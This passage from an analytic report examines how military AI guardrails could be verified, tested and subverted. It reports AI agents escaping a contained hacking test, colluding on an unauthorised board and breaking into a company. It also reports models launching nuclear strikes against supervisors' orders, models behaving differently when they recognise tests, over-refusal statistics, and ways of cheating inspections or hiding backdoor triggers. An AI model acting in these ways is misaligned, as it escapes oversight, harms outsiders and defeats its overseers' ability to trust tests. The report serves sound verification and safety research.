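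A successful inspection would show that AI elsewhere in the drone could not have fired the weapon on the day of the visit. It would also reveal the design of the release mechanism, though Mittelsteadt expects engineers to keep secret technology out of any part they know inspectors will see. He also accepts that openness increases the risk of cyberattack. This is still a design proposal, and many current weapons are too interconnected to divide this way.

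This method would also reveal little about a system like Maven, where the AI affects the weapon through a person. Inspectors who traced the order would always find a human source, even if that human approved whatever the software proposed.

Inspectors could instead look for specialised AI chips. If the weapons subsystem has no such chips and no connection to other subsystems, AI probably doesn't control it. This check exposes less than reading code. But ordinary processors can also run AI, and Mittelsteadt warns that they may be enough for small drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, nevertheless considers a missing AI chip strong evidence that a drone can't act autonomously. Mittelsteadt's caution seems safer for small drones, since a model that only has to recognise a truck may run on a modest processor.

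The owner can load new software after the inspectors leave. One remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Mittelsteadt notes that a common hash function turns all 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a single line of characters. The same file always produces the same hash, any change produces a different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file. Inspectors could take away a hash of the drone's code, return a year later and check that it still matches, without keeping a copy of the code.

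But if the drone's own software calculates the second hash, altered software could repeat the first one. Mittelsteadt suggests that a separate sensor could monitor the computer's faint radio emissions and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar technique detected injected malware more than 99 percent of the time. Wear, power lines and radar jammers could distort the sensor's readings, and a rival might use it to eavesdrop on the code. The sensor would probably also miss changes to trained refusals, because a model with altered weights can perform the same sequence of calculations on different numbers.

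### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. They propose checking after each attack whether a human ordered it. They accept that states regularly obey some bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, without any checks. But a breach of that ban leaves blinded soldiers as evidence, while the damage from a drone strike may not show whether a human ordered it.

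Their scheme, which Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, developed further, would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, calculates the record's hash and stores it with the time of the firing command.
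3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks and ask for the full records. They hash each record and compare the result with the hash they already hold.

If the hashes match, the state hasn't altered the record since the attack. The times show whether the human command came before the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with the station.

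Gubrud and Altmann say that someone who stole the database would learn nothing useful, because it would contain only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the times would still reveal how many attacks a military carried out and when. An opened record reveals more, including how good the sensors are and how operators work, though the delay of several months makes this information less useful to an enemy.

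Hashing is a mature technology, and armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, but the rest is much less developed. In 2024 Altmann wrote that engineers still had to develop and test the boxes, and that researchers needed to study systematically how states might cheat.

#### How many records should inspectors open?

Inspectors can't watch every video, so they would open a random sample. If a share *p* of the records show violations and the inspectors open *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one violation is:

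1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the archive is very large and 2 percent of its records show an attack without a human order. If inspectors open 150 records at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the records show violations, they need to open about 3,000 for the same chance. The number of records needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3 divided by the violation rate. At an hour per record, 150 records would take one inspector about a month, and 3,000 would take roughly a year and a half.

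These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they notice only half, they need twice as many records. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare events. If one attack in an archive of 10,000 was illegal, a sample of 150 has a 1.5 percent chance of including it. Altmann would therefore also let inspectors demand the records of suspicious attacks, such as those in which weapons reacted faster than a human could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

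The calculation fails if the violations aren't in the archive. Suppose a state records 10,000 attacks carried out under human control, then carries out 200 autonomous attacks with the recorders off. About 2 percent of its attacks broke the rule, but the inspectors could open all 10,000 records and find no violations.

The box on the weapon is supposed to prevent this, because it would record a shot that had no matching command. But a state could build weapons without boxes or remove the boxes. Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack are a particular problem. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station beforehand, but this would leave all the evidence with the state under suspicion.

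It would be better to start from attacks that somebody else observed. The country under attack could give inspectors a list of 150 strikes, and the attacker would have to produce a sealed record for each. If 2 percent of all attacks went unrecorded and the list is a fair sample, the chance that at least one listed strike has no record is again about 95 percent. However, the inspectors would have to match each strike to the right record, and the country under attack might invent a few strikes.

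A state could also stage a false record, with an actor at the controls, and seal that. Even a genuine record shows only that an operator pressed the button, not whether they thought about it first. But the same method could help check other guardrails. A military could seal the version of the no-strike list that its software checked before each attack, and inspectors could later see whether a hospital that was hit was on the list.

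### Showing which model is running

Attestation is cryptographic or hardware-backed evidence that a particular machine is running a particular program or model. When the machine loads a model, a chip calculates the model's hash and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. An inspector checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer, then compares the hash with that of the model the inspectors tested.

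Some chips can also run programs in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into, which manufacturers call confidential computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that rival states could use this to test each other's models. The two states would agree on a test program and examine its code. The owner would then supply the model's weights and the inspectors would supply their questions, both encrypted. The sealed area would decrypt them, run the test and release only the agreed kind of result, such as "refused 1,990 of 2,000 requests to propose a protected site". The inspectors never get the weights, and the owner never gets the questions, so it can't train its model on them.

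This would show that a particular model gave certain answers and that the attested machines run the same model. The comparison means little unless the hash covers the weights, the system prompt, the filters and anything an integrator has added.

Nvidia already sells chips with confidential computing, so companies can use simple versions now. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state, which could attack them in its own laboratories for months. A state that extracted a chip's signing key could sign any hash it liked. Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe an attestation from a chip designed in California, and American inspectors would have just as little reason to believe one from a Huawei chip.

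#### Proof without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. The friend holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. When she is right every time, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

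The owner of a military model could do something similar with harder mathematics. It would first publish a commitment to the weights, a string that works much like a hash. It would then run the model on each of the inspectors' questions and compute a proof that the answer came from those weights. The inspectors could check the proof on their own computers, so nobody would have to trust a chip. They would learn the answers and usually the general structure of the model.

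Researchers have produced such proofs for language models, but generating a proof takes far more computing than generating the answer, so the method is better suited to occasional tests than to live targeting. It also would not show that the targeting staff use the model whose weights the state committed to.

#### Swaps and updates

A state could run an approved model on an attested server for the inspectors while sending its real targeting requests to another machine. One answer would be to have the approved chip sign every target it proposes and include that signature in the sealed record of the attack. An inspector who opened the record could then check which model proposed the target, as well as whether a human gave the order.

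Honest updates are also a problem. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt changes the hash, just as deleting the ban on attacking hospitals would. Inspectors could see from the hash that something had changed, but not whether it mattered, so they would have to test every new version. A military that wants new commercial models within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon does, could be asking a rival for approval every month. It would probably insist on an exception for urgent wartime fixes, which a cheating state could also use.

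The time between checks also matters. Inspectors who visit twice a year could miss a filter that was off for five months. A chip that reported its hash every hour would narrow the gap, but a warship hiding from an enemy can't send hourly reports. The ship could store signed reports and hand them over afterwards, so its rival would eventually learn about a violation, but probably too late to respond as Nitze's standard requires.

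### Guarantees built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version of attestation. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, whose design would be public so that every government could examine it. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could sign statements such as "this chip ran only model X today" without revealing the data. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the keys and could also disable the chip.

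The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, such as by blocking a model from running without its filter. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that it might block the chip unless the owner installed regular updates, perhaps every three months. A military would be unlikely to accept that if a rival had any say over the updates, because its computers might stop working during a war. A processor that only reports is easier to imagine in military use.

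Nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure can resist a determined state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Baker and colleagues treat chip features as one of six layers of verification. Two more use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy data passing between chips so inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. Sensors measure power use and similar signals to estimate the chips' total work. Inspectors then repeat a sample of the declared jobs on a computer both sides trust, and check that the declared work accounts for the total. The remaining layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Inspectors could in principle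 verify compliance with any one layer, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

The devices would need thorough vetting, since a network tap has access to some of the most sensitive data in the building. Baker and colleagues also say that a cheater could probably get around the chip features and external devices until researchers solve a list of open problems.

The larger difficulty for military guardrails is that Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors accounted for all but 200,000 of them, less than 3 percent, they might rule out a large secret training run. But a targeting model that needs eight chips uses only 5,760 chip-hours a month, so the unexplained remainder could hide more than 30 copies. Baker and colleagues think chip features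 and network taps might still cover small deployments of frontier models, but sensors probably couldn't, because a small deployment would fall within their margin of error.

### Why training compute says little about a guardrail

Many proposals for AI treaties focus on training compute, the amount of calculation used to develop a model. Training compute leaves a physical trace in chips and electricity. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the idea of tracking the compute each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors now track nuclear material.

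Such monitoring could help show that a state isn't secretly training a very large model. But a model's training compute doesn't change when an administrator switches off its filter or deletes a line from its system prompt, and fine-tuning away a trained refusal adds very little. Scher and Thiergart call training compute a proxy for risk, and use it partly because it makes the options for verification easier to set out.

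In one of the more promising methods, engineers would restrict the data flowing in and out of groups of chips so that the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together but could still answer text requests. This would barely affect a targeting model in service, which mainly answers requests.

To check deployed guardrails, inspectors would have to monitor how the model is used. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because inspectors would need to know about every running copy. They suggest securing the weights so that they can't leave a particular data centre, and then watching that data centre closely. They also suggest designing models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, and it would give inspectors from both countries the same behaviour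 to test.

### Drones are harder to check than data centres

A large data centre stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors can install cameras and come back. Drones move, and there are far more of them. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million, according to Kallenborn. If 2 percent of a fleet had forbidden software and inspectors could recognise it, examining 150 drones at random would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that had it. But the owner could load that software onto the whole fleet within hours of the inspection.

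Special chips would help less in drones than in data centres. Petrie and colleagues say that a guarantee processor inside a drone might verify which constraints its software contains, but they call this more speculative. A technician could replace the chip when a war began, which they consider very difficult to prevent. Drones are also often out of contact, so they can't report regularly, and many destroy themselves when they attack.

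Drones have one advantage for investigators because they crash in enemy territory. Kallenborn describes how analysts can recover flight logs, images and components from the wreckage. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly chose its target without an operator or followed a pre-programmed route. Encryption and self-destruct devices limit what analysts can recover from military drones. The enemy also gets the evidence first and has a motive to tamper with it.

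### Systems that nobody declares

Inspectors can sometimes confirm that a nuclear weapon is absent. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, they used neutron detectors to check that objects declared non-nuclear really were, according to Sandia National Laboratories. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, rehearsed an inspection meant to show that a storage site contained no nuclear weapons, using radiation measurements and satellite images (*Menzingen Verification Experiment Report*, 2023).

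An equivalent search for AI would have to show that no computer in a military runs an undeclared targeting model. Nobody has a detector for such models, and inspectors couldn't examine every laptop and server even if the military let them, so they would depend on people.

Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Hundreds of workers might know about a secret data centre, while removing a filter might take only one administrator and one officer. However, a whistleblower could reveal things no chip can attest to, such as operators approving targets without looking at them.

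A whistleblower might also reveal secrets unrelated to the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, confidential channels that accept only reports about the agreed rules. They also outline ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, which would matter a great deal to a Chinese or Russian officer. Interviews are more predictable, since inspectors can question engineers separately and compare their answers, but a few well-prepared liars could still deceive the inspectors.

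Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, so they can look for systems that no treaty covers. They might intercept an order to switch off a filter, or recruit the administrator who carried it out. But other countries can't easily check what the agencies report. A government that accuses a rival of removing a guardrail may have to either publish its evidence, which could expose a source, or ask others to take its word.

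## Do guardrails work as intended when they are tested?

An inspector who knew exactly which model a rival was running would still need to know how well its guardrails work. A guardrail can fail by letting through something it should have blocked (a miss) or by blocking a legitimate and lawful request that resembles a forbidden one (an over-refusal). A good test counts both, because a model could avoid one kind of failure entirely by refusing everything or refusing nothing.

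Reducing one kind of failure often increases the other. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a threshold. It receives 10,000 requests, and 100 of them are forbidden (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Forbidden requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| 50 | 5 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |

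Lowering the threshold stops 25 more forbidden requests but blocks 891 more legitimate ones. Engineers can sometimes reduce both errors at once, for example by giving the filter information about who is asking. Without such improvements, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Trained refusals have no threshold to adjust, but developers face a similar choice when they pick the examples that teach a model what to decline.

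The choice is especially awkward for armed forces because their legitimate requests often look like forbidden ones. An officer trying to protect a convoy and a militant planning to ambush it may both ask where it is most vulnerable.

### Refusals of legitimate military questions

The main measurement of over-refusal comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops language models for military use. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since high refusal rates in general-purpose models are a reason to buy a specialised one. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. Their main writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans looked for questions that soldiers would commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe.

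The team put the questions to 31 public models and three of the company's own. Software searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't". A second model then sorted the flagged answers into refusals, deflections (vague or evasive replies) and admissions that the model lacked the information. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 |
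| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet also gave a blank response in 12.8 percent of cases. FitzGerald and colleagues think a filter probably caused these blanks. They count them separately because a filter is much easier to change than a model's own behaviour.

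EdgeRunner 20B, one of the company's own products, did almost as badly as the worst public model. It is a military version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that refused 97.0 percent of the questions. Extra training on military material barely changed the refusal rate. A military that buys a specialised model may therefore inherit refusals that neither it nor its supplier chose.

These figures don't measure how often a model would refuse a soldier in ordinary work, because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse. If one in 50 of a unit's questions were like these and GPT-5.2 answered all the others, it would refuse about 2 percent of the total.

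Refusal rates also depend on how questions are worded. The team had three models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the best 1,500. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate fell from 25.8 percent on the original questions to 8.9 percent on the variations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60.3 to 29.2 percent. Models that often refused the original questions generally often refused the variations too, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single percentage.

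The scoring would count an evasive reply as an answer if it contained none of the stock phrases. Three judging models agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time, but the team had no human judgments to compare them with. The company keeps the veterans' questions private, though American military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them.

A more basic limitation is that the test contains no requests that a model should refuse, so a model with no guardrails would get a perfect score. GPT-5.2's result might come from a guardrail that would also stop nearly every terrorist, or from one that reacts to military vocabulary and would miss a well-disguised request. To find out which, someone would have to run the same models on a matched set of forbidden questions. The results also describe public models from 2025 and early 2026, and government versions such as Claude Gov may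 refuse less often.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Misses are harder to count because testers first have to decide what the guardrail should have stopped. Much of the military research concerns escalation, in which a model recommends or takes a more violent step than its operators would want. Researchers usually measure this by having models act as governments in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which eight copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models and ran each one ten times in each of three scenarios, without telling the models that the world was simulated.

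All five models escalated early on, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions. In one case its output justified the attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 launched them in 0.13 to 0.21 percent of its actions, depending on the scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

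These models are obsolete, but the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base is still useful because studies seldom compare a model with and without its trained restraint. The difference suggests that the training helped a great deal, but it doesn't show which part helped, because an untuned model is bad at following any instructions, including peaceful ones. GPT-3.5 had also been through this sort of training and still launched.

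That simulation permitted nuclear strikes, so a model that used one broke no rule. Xu and colleagues tested something closer to a guardrail in 2025. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that they ran 14,400 simulations and found that stronger reasoning often made catastrophic behaviour and deception more likely. Fujimoto and Benz report that the study covered 12 models and found cases of models launching nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. An order is a weak guardrail if the system that receives it can still carry out the forbidden action.

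#### The effect of a deadline

Newer models still use nuclear weapons in games, and how readily they do so depends heavily on the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The software sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

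| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small numbers, since each model played only 14 sides (counting both sides when it played itself). The last column is misleading on its own because both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, the accident rule had escalated a lesser, though still extreme, choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

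GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only scenarios without deadlines would have considered it the most restrained of the three models. Payne did not vary the deadlines independently of the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. He still concludes that safety tests need to vary time pressure, which seems right because so much military decision-making happens under it.

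GPT-5.2's restraint led it to lose all four of its no-deadline games against other models, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. A military might consider such an adviser defective, much as it might a model that refuses lawful questions. None of the models chose any of the eight concession options, even when they were losing. Their most accommodating move was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 percent of their choices.

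#### Asking the same question five times

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) from CSIS and the data company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 multiple-choice questions by changing the country and the wording. They put each question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

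In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and chose threats in 8 to 22 percent. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the right advice may differ too.

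The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a tester who asks the question once has an 80 percent chance of missing it. Consistency doesn't imply safety, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

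GPT-5.2's results in Payne's games and in this benchmark look completely different, partly because Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent of its games, so the difference in counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Payne's players also had an opponent, a memory of earlier turns, a game to win and occasional accidents.

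Quoting either number as GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use would therefore be wrong, because both depend on the set-up, and neither set-up closely resembles a staff officer asking a model for three options. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice question leaves out options such as private signals and requests for more information. When they let models reject the listed answers in a small sample of questions, the models did so in 19 percent of the escalation cases.

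Comparing the models with humans would help, but Jensen and colleagues do not do this. In a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which both they and Payne cite, language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experiment used older models, but it suggests that the concern about aggression isn't just an artefact of asking about nuclear war.

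### Agents that exceeded their limits

War games offer a model a list of actions. An agent with access to computers can find actions that nobody listed.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a supposedly contained test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them and were less interested in stealing the answers.

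The isolation failed, and so did the monitoring that should have detected this. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

The incident shows that a developer can be wrong about what its agents can reach. We can't infer from it how often a military agent would do something similar, because no military system was involved and these agents had been given hacking tasks. But if a navy's agents escaped from a test like this and broke into a foreign company, the foreign government might reasonably take it for an attack by the state.

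In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The testing worked as it should, because the company found the problem before releasing the model to the public. But "not reliably" could mean one failure in ten or one in ten thousand, and a military buyer would need to know the failure rate.

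Guardrails are also vulnerable to outside attackers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they examined. But for one type of request, the time they needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

### What a clean test proves

If testers send a model 3,000 forbidden requests and it refuses every one, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. The calculation is the same one an inspector uses to decide how many attack records to open.

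The test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million decisions, though the true number could be zero. At the pace of Maven's first day in the Iran war (more than 1,000 targets), a guardrail that failed once in every 1,000 proposals would let through about one forbidden target a day.

Testers who want to show that a guardrail fails less than once in a million decisions need about three million trials without a failure. This is expensive but possible for a language model. Flying a drone three million times to see whether it stops at a border is impractical, so the testers would have to rely on simulations and on evidence that the simulations are accurate.

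The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and asked each 100 times, they would have 3,000 answers but only 30 situations. In the worst case, where a model always behaves the same way in a given situation, finding no failures would show only that it fails in fewer than about 10 percent of situations. Jensen and colleagues treat each scenario as one unit for a similar reason, even though they have hundreds of thousands of answers.

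Above all, the 3,000 requests have to resemble the ones the system will receive in use, because a larger sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative one.

### When the field differs from the test

A test can include the right conditions in the wrong proportions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If testers showed such a model 3,000 scenes, 2,900 in forests and 100 in deserts, and it made no mistakes, its overall failure rate would look lower than 0.1 percent. But the 100 desert scenes would only show that its failure rate in deserts is below about 3 percent. If the army then fought in a desert, a million decisions could include 30,000 failures.

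Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes at one test site, it may become too closely fitted to that site and get worse in places it once handled well. They also warn that performance can drift after deployment. Continuous monitoring would help catch this, but not every official in the GAO survey knew whether their system would have it.

The stakes can change a model's behaviour as well. In Payne's games, Claude's action matched its announced intention 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict. At the middle level, 70 percent of the time it did something more violent than it had announced. The games allowed bluffing, so this wasn't a violation. But a tester who had watched only the early turns would have badly overestimated how well Claude's statements predicted its actions.

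#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because a request looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing.

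A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently when it does, but if it does behave differently, a clean result is weaker evidence. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of the 3,000 test requests and always refuses those, whatever it would do in the field. Only the other 600 provide evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. If it recognises all 3,000, the test provides no evidence of its behaviour in use. A deliberate backdoor is even harder to catch, because its trigger may never appear in a test.

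War games are probably easy for a model to recognise as tests because they use invented countries and tidy lists of options. Testers could instead replay real requests from a military network, with the dates and names intact. The military holds the logs needed to do this, while outside researchers have to write their own scenarios.

#### Human approval

Nearly all of these tests examine a model by itself, although militaries say that a human will make the decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. If militaries rely on human control as a guardrail, testers also need to measure how people make these decisions.

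Rivera and colleagues worry that officers could come to follow a model's advice with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge. If a targeting aid makes one bad proposal in 100, a fresh, sceptical reviewer who catches 90 percent of the bad ones misses one in every 1,000 proposals, while a tired reviewer who catches 20 percent misses eight.

A military could test how well reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many they find. It should run the test late in a long shift and at a realistic pace, since an exercise in which everyone expects mistakes will make the reviewers look better than they are. It should also keep the planted errors rare, because someone who has just approved 500 sound proposals may check the next one less carefully than someone who finds a mistake every few minutes.

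### Are laboratory tests enough?

Some safety engineers think tests like these can't justify putting a model in a military system. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering but not its discipline. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think AI developers have weakened such terms so much that the terms can be used to support claims nobody can verify.

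The central question for Khlaaf and Myers West is "How safe is safe enough?" They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks, while the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no such agreed limit, so the companies that sell the systems are in practice setting it themselves.

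A refusal rate can't be compared with a limit like Starr's until someone estimates how many deaths result when the guardrail fails. Suppose a targeting system makes a million proposals a year in a region of a million people, its guardrail fails in 0.1 percent of them, and one failure in ten kills a civilian. That makes 100 deaths a year, which equals Starr's limit for a power station. These inputs are invented, and nobody has proposed that limit for a war. But without estimates of this kind, a ministry's report of 99.9 percent compliance doesn't show whether its system is safe.

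Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the common defence that a model only has to do better than the average human. AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people, they say, so the two can pose very different risks even when their average scores are similar. This is a good argument against relying on averages, but a less persuasive one for ignoring human performance altogether. A commander who turns off a targeting aid still has to choose targets, and removing the aid isn't safer if staff would hit more schools without it.

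Engineers rarely rely on testing alone for dangerous machines. They also study the design, work out how each part could fail and add backups. This is much harder with a language model because nobody can read its rules from the weights. Any case that the model is safe therefore depends far more on tests than it would for a bridge or a reactor.

Researchers who run these tests can reply that the tests are still the best evidence available. A military that ignored laboratory results would have little to rely on except the supplier's assurances. Many of the researchers are also modest about their results. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say there is no reliable way to predict how such agents would behave in complex real situations. Jensen and colleagues want militaries to test each finished system separately, with its own prompts, documents and tools.

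This reply is strongest when a guardrail fails a test. One nuclear strike against a supervisor's orders shows that a model can disobey an order, but 3,000 refusals in a row don't show that it won't. A failed test can therefore be a good reason to keep a model out of a role. Passing is a reason to consider the model, but the more harm a single failure could do, the more other evidence a buyer should want.

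Some of that evidence can come from combining the model with simpler guardrails. If a model proposes a protected site once in 1,000 decisions, and a separate no-strike check misses one in 100 of those, a protected site should get past both in only about ten of every million decisions. But that holds only if the two fail independently, which they wouldn't if both relied on the same outdated record, like the one for the school in Minab.

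## Can a guardrail itself be malicious?

A military that adds a separate no-strike check gets some protection against a model's mistakes. But the check is another component that someone else may have built, and it can stop an attack. If it has a hidden second purpose, this precaution makes the military more vulnerable.

A malicious guardrail is a constraint that looks like a safety measure but also serves a harmful purpose its users don't know about. Restrictions a supplier announces, such as Anthropic's limits on Claude, don't fit this definition, even if the buyer considers them harmful.

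### Why a constraint is a good hiding place

A saboteur could hide a secret rule almost anywhere in a targeting system, but most of the software only makes recommendations, while a guardrail can block an attack. If the saboteur altered the part that ranks targets, an enemy bomber might rank lower, but an officer could still select it. A secret rule in a no-strike filter could prevent the officer from attacking the bomber at all.

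Users also expect a filter to step in only occasionally and to err on the side of caution. They see few vetoes to compare, and a strange one looks like a harmless mistake. Wrongful vetoes also leave less evidence than wrongful strikes. If a filter blocks an attack on a bomber, the only trace may be a log entry, whereas journalists and investigators ask what happened when a missile hits a school and kills people.

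An officer who becomes suspicious of the software that protects hospitals and asks to switch it off will look reckless, and will probably take the blame if a missile hits a hospital soon afterwards. Few colleagues may be able to check the officer's suspicion, because militaries have good reasons to keep a filter's exact settings secret.

All of this is also true of honest guardrails, so it isn't evidence against any particular one. A guardrail is also poorly suited to hiding some kinds of sabotage, because it can stop a weapon from firing but usually can't make one fire. The closest a saboteur could come to making one fire is to leave one group's hospitals off the protected list.

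### Five ways a guardrail can do harm

| Case | What the buyer believes | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | A filter vetoes attacks on protected sites | It vetoes every attack when a secret pattern appears in the image |
| Selective protection | A filter vetoes attacks on civilian aircraft | It also vetoes attacks on one country's bombers |
| Someone else's switch | The software locks itself if thieves steal it | The supplier's government can lock it during a war |
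| Leaking monitor | Logs go to an auditor who looks for misuse | An outsider reads the logs and learns what the military is watching |
| Honest rule with side effects | A drone breaks off its attack when it loses radio contact | An enemy with a jammer can stop the attack |

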